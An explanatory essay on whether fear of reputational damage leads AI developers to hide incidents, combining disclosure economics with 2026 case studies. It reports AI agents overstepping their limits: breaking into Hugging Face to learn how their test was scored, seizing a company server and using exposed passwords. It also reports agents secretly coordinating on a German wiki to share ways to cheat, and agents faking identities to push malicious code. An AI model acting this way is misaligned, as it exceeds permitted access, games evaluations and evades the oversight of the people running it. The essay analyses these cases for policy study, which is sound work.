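# Does fear of reputational damage push AI developers to hide incidents?

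## What is an AI incident, and what would it mean to hide one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator has set. The company that developed the system is often the first to know about it, and sometimes the only one. A company that discloses an incident can lose customers, investors and political goodwill. Reputational damage means losses like these, which happen because others think worse of the company, and excludes fines, compensation and the cost of repairs. Since at least 2020, researchers in AI policy have worried that developers keep incidents quiet to avoid this damage. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because people use the word "incident" for different things, and partly because "hiding" can mean anything from a missing log file to a lie.

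In 2023, for example, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down Tessa, a chatbot that gave healthy eating tips. Tessa had reportedly given advice that could harm people seeking its help, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). The association didn't want the chatbot to give such advice, so this counts as an incident even if nobody could identify a specific user who was injured.

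A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to clear out old files, the assistant proposes a command that would also erase the customer records, and the programmer spots the mistake before running it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a case where the harm did occur, when an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI is at all similar, most of the lessons will come from events that harmed no one, which are also the easiest to hide.

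An event can be both an incident and a near miss. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. As Lemieux and Abouzeid point out in *Deviant Machines* (2026), the outcome was harmless only because the maintainer refused. This was an incident because the agents overstepped their limits, and also a near miss because no harm resulted.

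Bodies that track or regulate AI define incidents differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as involving actual harm and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill mostly with press reports, accepts both harm and near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that recent laws tend to be narrower, with the EU's AI Act mainly covering serious harm that has already happened. It also quotes the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, which defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". Read literally, that definition excludes anything a company manages to hide.

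The definition of an incident matters when judging a company's candour. Under the OECD's definition, a developer could truthfully say it had had no incidents even if its agents had broken out of their test environment ten times without harming anyone.

### From detection to disclosure

An AI agent that a developer sells to small businesses might delete a year of invoices while tidying a customer's accounts folder. Several people would have to act before the public heard about it, and any of them could fail to pass it on.

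Somebody must detect the incident, which means noticing the loss and working out that the AI system caused it. The customer may well blame a clerk. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution to AI as a separate filter for this reason. Automated monitoring helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The evidence may also be split among the developer, its cloud provider and the firms that build products on its model, so that none of them has all of it.

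Next, the support engineer who reads the complaint has to escalate it to someone with the authority to act, but may instead file it as just another bug. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. They classified four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) as explicitly describing a channel for escalation or whistleblowing, two as vague about it and five as not mentioning one. A company may still run a good channel without describing it publicly.

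The company can then tell the affected parties, here the customer and anyone else running the same version. It can also tell a regulator. Both count as notification, whether or not the company also tells the public, which is called public disclosure. The order of these steps varies, and taking one doesn't mean the others will follow. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting rules in the EU, California and New York do not require authorities to publish what companies tell them.

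When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the public AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, mostly from news coverage. Such databases will probably include a chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. They cannot include an incident known only to the developer's staff. They therefore do not directly measure underreporting, the gap between the incidents that should reach a reporting system and those that do.

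### Six kinds of conduct

People who accuse a company of "hiding" an incident may have any of the following in mind.

| Conduct | What happens | Is it a lie? | Does it break a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The company monitors little or keeps few records, so nobody there learns of the incident | No | Only where a law requires monitoring or records |
| Not escalating | An employee knows, but those who could act do not | No | Seldom in itself, though the company may miss a legal deadline as a result |
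| Not telling | Those in charge know and inform nobody outside | No, unless they deny it when asked | Only where a law or contract requires notice |
| Telling late | The news comes out after others could have used it | No | Only where a deadline applies |
| Telling in part | The company admits the incident but omits facts that matter | Not strictly; it can be a half-truth | Where the law prescribes the contents, or the omission makes the statement misleading |
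| Misleading | The company creates a false belief | Usually, though true statements can also deceive | Often, above all towards regulators, investors and customers |

Most silence about AI incidents is lawful, because the existing duties to report, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as narrow and fragmented, don't cover most uses of AI. Lawful silence can still hurt people. Wei and Heim give the example of US states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws. Companies then kept quiet even about breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

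Not looking for incidents is the hardest of the six to judge. A company with no record of an incident may simply have missed it. But Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms which fear lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation. If a company doesn't know about an incident for that reason, it seems fair to call that hiding. An engineer's failure to pass on a bug report is not hiding, unless managers have taught staff that bad news is unwelcome.

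In practice the categories are hard to tell apart, especially under vague rules. When US law left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered the regulator in confusing language or insisted that the problem was unrelated to safety. According to Wei and Heim, one manufacturer later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. Some of these responses were probably lies, but others may have been a lawyer's honest reading of a bad rule.

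### Kinds of reporting

Whether a company can stay silent about an incident depends on whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires a company to report defined kinds of events by a deadline. Voluntary reporting is not required by any law. Wei and Heim find that mandates in other industries generally cover severe harm, while systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary.

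Reporting systems also differ in who learns the reporter's identity. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows it but does not reveal it, while in anonymous reporting only the reporter knows it. Anonymity offers more protection, but it prevents investigators from contacting the reporter with questions. Confidential systems often use de-identification, which means removing details that show who reported or which company was involved.

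These choices can be combined freely. EU aviation law has both mandatory and voluntary reporting and requires reports to be de-identified. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this as proof that the law can require people to report without punishing them when they do. De-identification may be harder in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and a reader who knows their products could often guess which one a report describes.

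### Why one company's silence matters to others

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that incident reports are valuable because they help limit further harm, expose weaknesses in existing controls and inform the fixes. Much of that value goes to people outside the reporting company, while the company itself bears the embarrassment. If the invoice-deleting agent failed because of a flaw common to many agents, a report would let every developer check for the flaw and every customer make a backup.

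*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early statement of this worry. It defined AI incidents broadly, as undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm", and observed that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, such as "public relations risks", while the benefits spread widely. Developers therefore have reason to report mainly good outcomes, which gives the public, regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks. The paper proposed that a neutral third party collect incident reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names.

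A year later, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that reputational harm discourages individual developers from sharing their incidents, "especially if they cannot trust competitors to share similar incidents". They called this a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain if everyone shared, but each does better by holding back. If two developers each have ten incidents and only one publishes them, that developer looks less safe than its rival even though their records are the same.

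Some of the people who wrote this paper worked at OpenAI, so it is partly an insiders' account of the pressures on a developer. But it argues from incentives, giving a reason why a company might stay quiet without showing that any company did. Whether a company benefits from silence also depends on how likely the incident is to come out anyway. Brundage and colleagues also mention an example of openness, Microsoft's published analysis of what went wrong with its chatbot Tay. However, Tay had failed in public, so Microsoft had little left to hide.

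### What would show that reputation was the reason

A company's silence about an incident does not by itself reveal its motive. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, matches AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose in US securities filings. When a filing omitted the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept the cost to itself.

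The company may have stayed silent for many other reasons. It may not have noticed the incident, or may have thought an unclear rule didn't apply. It may have feared being sued. Wei and Heim report that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and liability among their top reasons for not reporting. It may have worried about exposing trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* uses the control of biological weapons to illustrate how this worry causes underreporting. Or it may have held back details of a security flaw until it had a fix, which is often responsible.

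To attribute a developer's silence about an incident to fear of reputational damage, one would need evidence that people with authority knew of the incident, when they knew, and why they kept quiet. The most direct evidence of motive would be an internal message or sworn testimony in which someone involved gives concern about the press, customers or investors as the reason. A note reading "our lawyers advise against comment" would not be enough, since it fits fear of a lawsuit at least as well.

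Where such documents are missing, it can help to compare situations that differ in publicity and little else. If companies report more once a regulator promises to withhold their names, while their legal duties and liability stay the same, concern for reputation is the likely reason they had held back. If they report more only once the law shields them from lawsuits, the likely reason is liability. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, meaning that the other side in a lawsuit could not demand them. This is decent evidence about fear of lawsuits but almost no evidence about fear of embarrassment.

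A company that promptly tells the regulator and the affected customers about an incident, but not the public, has clearly noticed it and understood that it matters. Fear of publicity is then a leading explanation for the company's public silence, along with protecting trade secrets and security. The timing of an announcement is weaker evidence. Announcing an incident just after a product launch, or an hour after a journalist's call, looks bad, but investigations take time and some coincidences are real. Volunteering an embarrassing incident that no outsider could have discovered is evidence that a developer isn't hiding incidents, but it is not conclusive, because a company might publish a mild incident to look candid while holding back a worse one.

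## When does it pay a company to stay silent?

Economists have worked on this question since around 1980, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They started from the argument that a seller should rarely profit from silence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot legally lie, but can be vague or say nothing. Suppose the seller promises "at least six apples". A seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does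 best by stating the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now gain by revealing theirs. The remaining silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the student with the lowest grade has no reason to.

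Suppose an AI developer has announced that it will test whether outsiders can trick its new agent into leaking passwords. The test date passes and the developer publishes nothing. Customers will suspect that the agent often leaks passwords, because if it had leaked them in only one of a thousand attempts, the developer would do better to publish that figure.

Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check the seller's claims afterwards, and that they know the seller has the information. If these assumptions held for AI incidents, a ban on lying would lead developers to disclose nearly all of them, even without a duty to report.

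Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and faces a buyer of "extreme skepticism". But Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which an AI developer's customers can't do. In another version, the buyer has time to absorb only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and thinks less of the product, but still doesn't learn the other facts. A developer that runs hundreds of safety tests and describes a dozen is in much the same position.

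### How silence survives

Disclosure costs are one thing that stops the unravelling. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, describes work from 1983 in which managers publish good news and withhold bad news because publishing anything is costly. According to the survey, the most convincing example of such a cost is giving competitors information they can use.

Suppose a student who proves their grade loses the equivalent of 0.2 grade points. With Smith's evenly spread grades, students below 2.4 stay silent, and employers assume they have the group's average, 2.2. A student with a 2.3 would end up with the equivalent of 2.1 by proving it, so silence is better. A student with exactly 2.4 would end up with 2.2 either way, which is why the cutoff falls there. Employers are right about the silent students on average, but they can't tell a 2.3 from a 2.0.

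A company can also benefit from silence when outsiders don't know whether it has any news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without helping a competitor. One answer is that some managers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, so outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news.

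In the student example, let q be the chance that a student has lost the transcript. Employers then value a silent student at

(q × 3.0 + (1 − q) × s × m) / (q + (1 − q) × s)

where 3.0 is the average of all students, s is the share of students with grades below the cut-off for revealing them, and m is the average grade of that group. The cut-off is the grade that exactly equals this value. If one student in ten has lost the transcript, the cut-off is 2.48, and 24% of those who still have theirs keep it hidden. If half have lost theirs, the cut-off rises to 2.83 and 41% hide. The more plausible it is that a silent person has nothing to show, the more people with bad news can afford silence.

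Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI developer has an incident to report. Everyone knows that a company has annual profits, and Smith doubts that a firm could lack any useful information about them. But an incident can happen on any day or not at all, so outsiders don't know when to expect news of one. A developer with a clean record would like to prove it, but has no document showing that nothing went wrong.

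Suppose one developer in ten has had a serious incident this quarter and all of them keep quiet. A customer should then put the chance that any silent developer is hiding an incident at 10%. If half of the affected developers come forward, the chance falls to about 5% for each developer that is still silent. Silence does very little damage to a developer's reputation in either case. It would do far more if customers believed that nine developers in ten had had an incident, because a company that never reported any would then look dishonest or careless.

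Many customers may not know that a particular kind of failure exists. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a single seller whose customers include some who know that a product might have a harmful side effect and others who have never thought of it. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the seller is to disclose. However, the seller is more willing to disclose if it can inform the aware customers without alerting the others. An AI developer might do this by warning its large corporate clients under a confidentiality clause without telling ordinary users.

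A leak can expose a company's earlier silence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news on their own. In their model, if managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, they must have been withholding it. In practice, a developer that answers a leaked story with a reassuring analysis of its logs may have written the analysis overnight, but one dated three weeks earlier would strongly suggest that the developer had been withholding it.

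### A rule for a single incident

A manager who has just learned of an incident can weigh the choice with four quantities. D is the cost of disclosing, including lost sales and hostile headlines. b is the benefit of disclosing, L is the cost if the company stays silent and someone finds out, and p is the chance of that happening. Disclosure pays if

D − b < p × L

The benefit of disclosing, b, is easy to overlook. Smith notes that managers volunteer bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure. An AI developer that discloses an incident may also get help with a fix or keep the trust of a customer it warned in time. L is normally larger than D because, when a hidden incident comes out, the public learns of both the incident and the concealment.

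Suppose D is 10, b is 5, L is 40 and p is 0.15, with costs in millions of dollars. If an incident is twice as damaging, D is 20 and L is 80, while b stays at 5.

| Incident | Chance of discovery (p) | Net cost of speaking (D − b) | Expected cost of silence (p × L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.15 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.15 × 40 = 6 | Disclose |
| Larger | 0.15 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | Stay silent |
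| Smaller | 0.30 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.30 × 40 = 12 | Disclose |
| Larger | 0.30 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0.30 × 80 = 24 | Disclose |

At a 15% chance of discovery, the company admits the smaller incident and hides the larger one. At 30% it admits both. Higher stakes favour silence only when the chance of discovery is below 25%, which is the ratio of D to L in this example. Above that, the company does better to disclose however large the incident is. When the chance is 15%, it does better to hide any incident more than 1.25 times as damaging as the smaller one, and every other chance below 25% has a similar cutoff.

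This assumes that the benefit of candour, b, stays fixed as the damage grows. If b doubled too, the company would lose 10 by disclosing the larger incident and 12 by hiding it, so it would disclose. Admitting a grave incident may earn more credit than admitting a trivial one, but probably not in proportion to the damage.

 Managers will have to guess.

A company may stay silent about a near miss, even when admitting it would do little harm, because outsiders are unlikely to find out and disclosure brings no benefit. If admitting it would do 2 units of harm, and exposure would do 8 but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected harm from silence is 0.4 units, compared with 2 from disclosure.

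The chance that an incident will be discovered depends mostly on who else has seen the evidence. When an AI agent damages someone else's systems, the victim may disclose the incident first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by an AI agent five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own servers, discovery would have depended on OpenAI's staff.

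A manager's own interests can also favor silence. Verrecchia mentions that managers may care about the company's value today because they might not be there later. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of being discovered, but half of the discoveries would come after the responsible manager has left. That manager faces only a 15% chance of discovery while still in the job, and so hides the larger incident even though disclosure would be better for the company.

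The rule also assumes that silence does the company no harm until someone finds out about the incident. This is roughly right while outsiders have no idea that anything happened. Once they suspect something, they start to think worse of the company even without proof, so the expected loss from staying silent is greater than p × L.

### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

Companies choose whether to disclose the incidents they know about, but also how hard to look for others. A duty to report what they find can make looking less attractive.

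In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (a 1984 working paper, published as an article in 1985), Matthews and Postlewaite analysed a seller who can test a product before selling it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who hear nothing suspect that the seller tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller has reason to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, and buyers trust them to obey, buyers conclude that a silent seller never tested. This hurts the seller less than the suspicion of a bad result would, so the seller has less reason to test.

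Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also found that a duty to disclose weakens sellers' incentive to gather information. Shavell thought this could be good, because sellers who are free to hide bad results may spend too much searching for good ones. That argument is weaker for AI incidents, because a company often needs the information to prevent another incident.

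The larger incident in the table, which has a 15% chance of discovery, illustrates this. Suppose old agent logs may contain evidence of it, and finding and fixing the flaw would save the company 8. Suppose also that the public is more forgiving of a company that didn't know, so such a company would lose 40 instead of 80 if exposed.

- If the company doesn't look, its expected cost is 0.15 × 40 = 6.
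- If it looks, fixes the flaw and keeps quiet, its expected cost is 12 − 8 = 4.
- If it looks and must disclose what it finds, its cost is 15 − 8 = 7.

If the company has no duty to report, it searches the logs, fixes the flaw and hides what it found. A duty to report leads it not to search them, so the public still learns nothing and the flaw stays in place.

Tougher enforcement of disclosure rules doesn't necessarily help. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that decides whether to investigate its product and risks a fine if it withholds the findings. Stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also reduced investigation, so the best policy in their model sometimes tolerates a little withholding.

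Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a law requires a company to report only what comes up in a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standards for that assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all.

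How much this matters for AI is uncertain. A developer has to test its agent to find out whether customers will want it, and a reporting law is unlikely to change that. The temptation not to look for problems is probably strongest when looking has little commercial value, as with keeping detailed records of what agents do inside the company or searching old logs for near misses.

### Rewarding companies that report themselves

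Regulators can also lower the penalty for those who come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how far to lower it. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator catches 15% of violators. Someone who stays silent expects to pay 15. If the regulator charges those who confess slightly less than 15, they will all confess. Violators still expect to pay about 15, so the law deters as well as before, and the regulator no longer has to investigate people who have turned themselves in.

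Reputational damage complicates this because the regulator doesn't control it. If the larger incident, with its 15% chance of discovery, also carries a fine of 30 for the incident itself, the expected loss from silence is 0.15 × (80 + 30) = 16.5. A company that reports publicly and pays the full fine loses 15 + 30 = 45, so it stays silent. Kaplow and Shavell's discount would cut the fine to just under its expected value of 4.5, but the company would still lose almost 19.5 by reporting. It would do better by reporting only if the fine were below 1.5.

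A legally generous discount on the fine may therefore be too small to persuade a company that fears bad publicity to report. If the reputational damage were somewhat greater, even waiving the whole fine would not be enough. The regulator could then keep the company's name confidential, which reduces D, or raise the chance of discovery. A larger fine for concealment would also discourage silence, but based on Dahm and colleagues' model, it might lead the company to look less for incidents.

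Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This is the reverse of Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, because a company that discloses an incident faces questions from regulators and the press that its silent rivals avoid.

### When companies share a reputation

One developer's accident can hurt all its rivals. If an agent from one company empties a customer's bank account, people may stop trusting agents in general, and legislators may restrict all of them. A company has no reason to count its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. If it does have an accident, its rivals may prefer that it stay quiet.

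Whether competitors benefit when a company discloses an incident depends on what the public blames. If people blame the company's carelessness, its customers may move to competitors, which is the collective action problem that Avin and colleagues described. If people blame the technology, the whole industry loses customers, but the company that disclosed the incident loses fewer to its rivals. A developer might therefore find it easier to admit a flaw that its competitors are known to share.

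One company's admission can also lead to others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries. Dye's earlier argument offers an explanation. After Citibank's announcement, investors had good reason to think that other banks held similar news, so a silent bank could no longer pass for one with nothing to report.

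The same could happen in AI. If one developer reports that its agents sometimes hide their mistakes, researchers and journalists will know what to look for in other developers' agents. Suppose this raises a rival's chance of discovery from 15% to 30%. In the table, that is enough to make the rival disclose the larger incident. But the first developer to report gains nothing from this, so each may wait for another to go first.

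### Other motives for silence

D can include more than reputational damage. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, name intellectual property, reputation, legal liability and doubts about competitors as the main obstacles for developers. They also worry that malicious people could exploit reported information. D should also include fear of regulation, since a reported incident may lead to inspections or increase support for a stricter law.

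These motives lead to different behaviour, as the table sets out.

| Motive | Where silence should be greatest | What the company should still be willing to do | What should get it to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Embarrassing incidents that outsiders don't know about, even if nobody was hurt | Tell a regulator that will keep its name secret | Confidentiality, or news that is about to come out anyway |
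| Liability | Incidents with an identifiable victim who could sue | Discuss near misses that harmed nobody | A rule that keeps reports out of court |
| Trade secrets | Technical causes that would help a competitor | Say that the incident happened and what harm it did | Permission to leave out the technical details |
| Regulation | Incidents that officials could use to justify inspections or new rules | Warn customers or other developers privately | A promise that reports won't trigger penalties or extra inspections |
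| Security | Flaws that an attacker could still exploit | Tell the people who can fix the flaw | A working fix |

How a company responds after news of an incident breaks is especially informative about why it stays silent. Fear of embarrassment best explains silence while the public doesn't know about the incident. Once the public knows, it tends to assume the worst, so a company worried only about its reputation should want to explain itself unless the truth is as bad as people think. If it still refuses to comment, liability or trade secrets become more likely reasons. If a company has fixed a security flaw and told its customers, it can no longer give security as the reason for saying nothing in public for another year.

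A company may have several motives for staying silent. After an agent deletes a client's records, the lawyers may worry about a lawsuit, the engineers about revealing how the agent works, and the sales team about next month's contracts. Removing one of these worries may not be enough to make the company report. If a regulator promises confidentiality and the company still doesn't report, the sales team's worry may still have been one of its motives, since the lawyers' fear of a lawsuit could be enough to keep it silent.

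## What have AI developers disclosed, delayed or kept quiet?

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's AI designs from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. Its sources said the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

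A person did the damage, so this was not an AI incident, but OpenAI knew about an embarrassing breach and said nothing in public for about fifteen months. Fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain the silence, because no customer data was lost and few people had grounds to sue. Protecting the designs probably doesn't either, because announcing the theft would not have revealed them. The remaining explanations are embarrassment, fear of government attention, and the executives' own explanation that the breach affected nobody outside the company. No public evidence shows which of these is correct.

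### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 of the agents in the test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a company server, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
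- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, told the software's maker about a flaw the next day and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
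- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after making the connection, but it had little to gain by waiting. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Discovery was therefore almost certain, so even a company that cared only about its reputation would have disclosed.

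The seven weeks before the break-in are harder to judge. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If so, this was a failure to escalate, not concealment by those leaders. However, OpenAI has given the only account of who knew what.

OpenAI's early statements were also incomplete. On 21 July the company credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs in May, June and early July (OpenAI, 2026). At a security conference on 5 August, it described the earlier message boards. In the August technical report, it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The people who wrote the July statement may not have known about those signals, because the investigation had barely begun.

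In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It did not name the services but said it was notifying their owners. Leaving out the names spares OpenAI some bad publicity but also protects the services, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noticed that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face's own post-mortem, published four weeks earlier, contained code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was nearly all prose. Trade secrets could explain some of this, but they could not easily explain leaving out a prompt for a published test, unless OpenAI had customised it.

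### The outside review

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclosed the terms of this arrangement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. One of these, on whether the test itself had encouraged the agents to misbehave, came from OpenAI. The agreement excluded several topics:

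- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- how it arose in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the intrusion went
- how well OpenAI investigated it and planned to fix the causes

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, though not their description of the terms.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers generous access. They had planned to spend two days at its offices, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact and let them question nine researchers. METR and Redwood took no payment. The reviewers wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in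 the attack, to read the transcripts. They warned that it made mistakes and that its readings might have been too favorable to the agents.

Critics objected to the terms. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for access and want to keep it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible.

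The review provides good evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about the managers. The reviewers had agreed not to look at OpenAI's response, so the review cannot show whether anyone at the company played down the warnings in May and June. A company would have reason to want that limit if it were worried about its reputation or if it expected to be in court. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and a nonprofit has sued.

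### The German wiki

While one group of OpenAI's agents was leaving notes on a company server, another was leaving them on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers that OpenAI didn't own. These agents had ordinary web research tasks and permission to browse. They made more than 15,000 edits, using the site to swap answers and ways to cheat. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents started posting there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. Activity surged from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

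The public found out on 4 September, when a group of independent researchers published their findings and Reuters reported them. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people also told the reporters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

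An OpenAI spokesperson denied to Reuters that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. The spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach, and that OpenAI had worked in good faith with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. The company also disputed one expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking. It said it could not respond properly to the researchers' findings because the researchers and Reuters had refused to share them before publication.

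The next day OpenAI acknowledged the incident in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full. OpenAI said it had traditionally treated misalignment as a research matter, and so reported it in research publications such as system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it had harmed the security of others. It added that it had already published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that it considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared".

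OpenAI conceded in the same statement that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. It said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use, and it promised a framework. It also said it was working with dozens of government agencies and still notifying parties that its models had affected less seriously. It did not say whether those parties included the people who run DseWiki.

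OpenAI's claim that it had shared similar cases has some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published nine days before the Reuters story, reported that agents in training had sometimes found outside channels for collaborating. It gave a "hypothetical example" in which agents hid messages in web addresses on a shared page, and called the example highly representative of what the company had seen. But the post did not disclose that thousands of such messages were on a real website whose moderator had spent weeks deleting them.

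#### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited for the news story before discussing the incident.

The evidence conflicts on when OpenAI learned of the agents' activity. The researchers found visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, after which the agents abruptly stopped. They inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down, which would mean June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes from this that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face. But Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials learned of it "weeks" before September, which suggests July or August.

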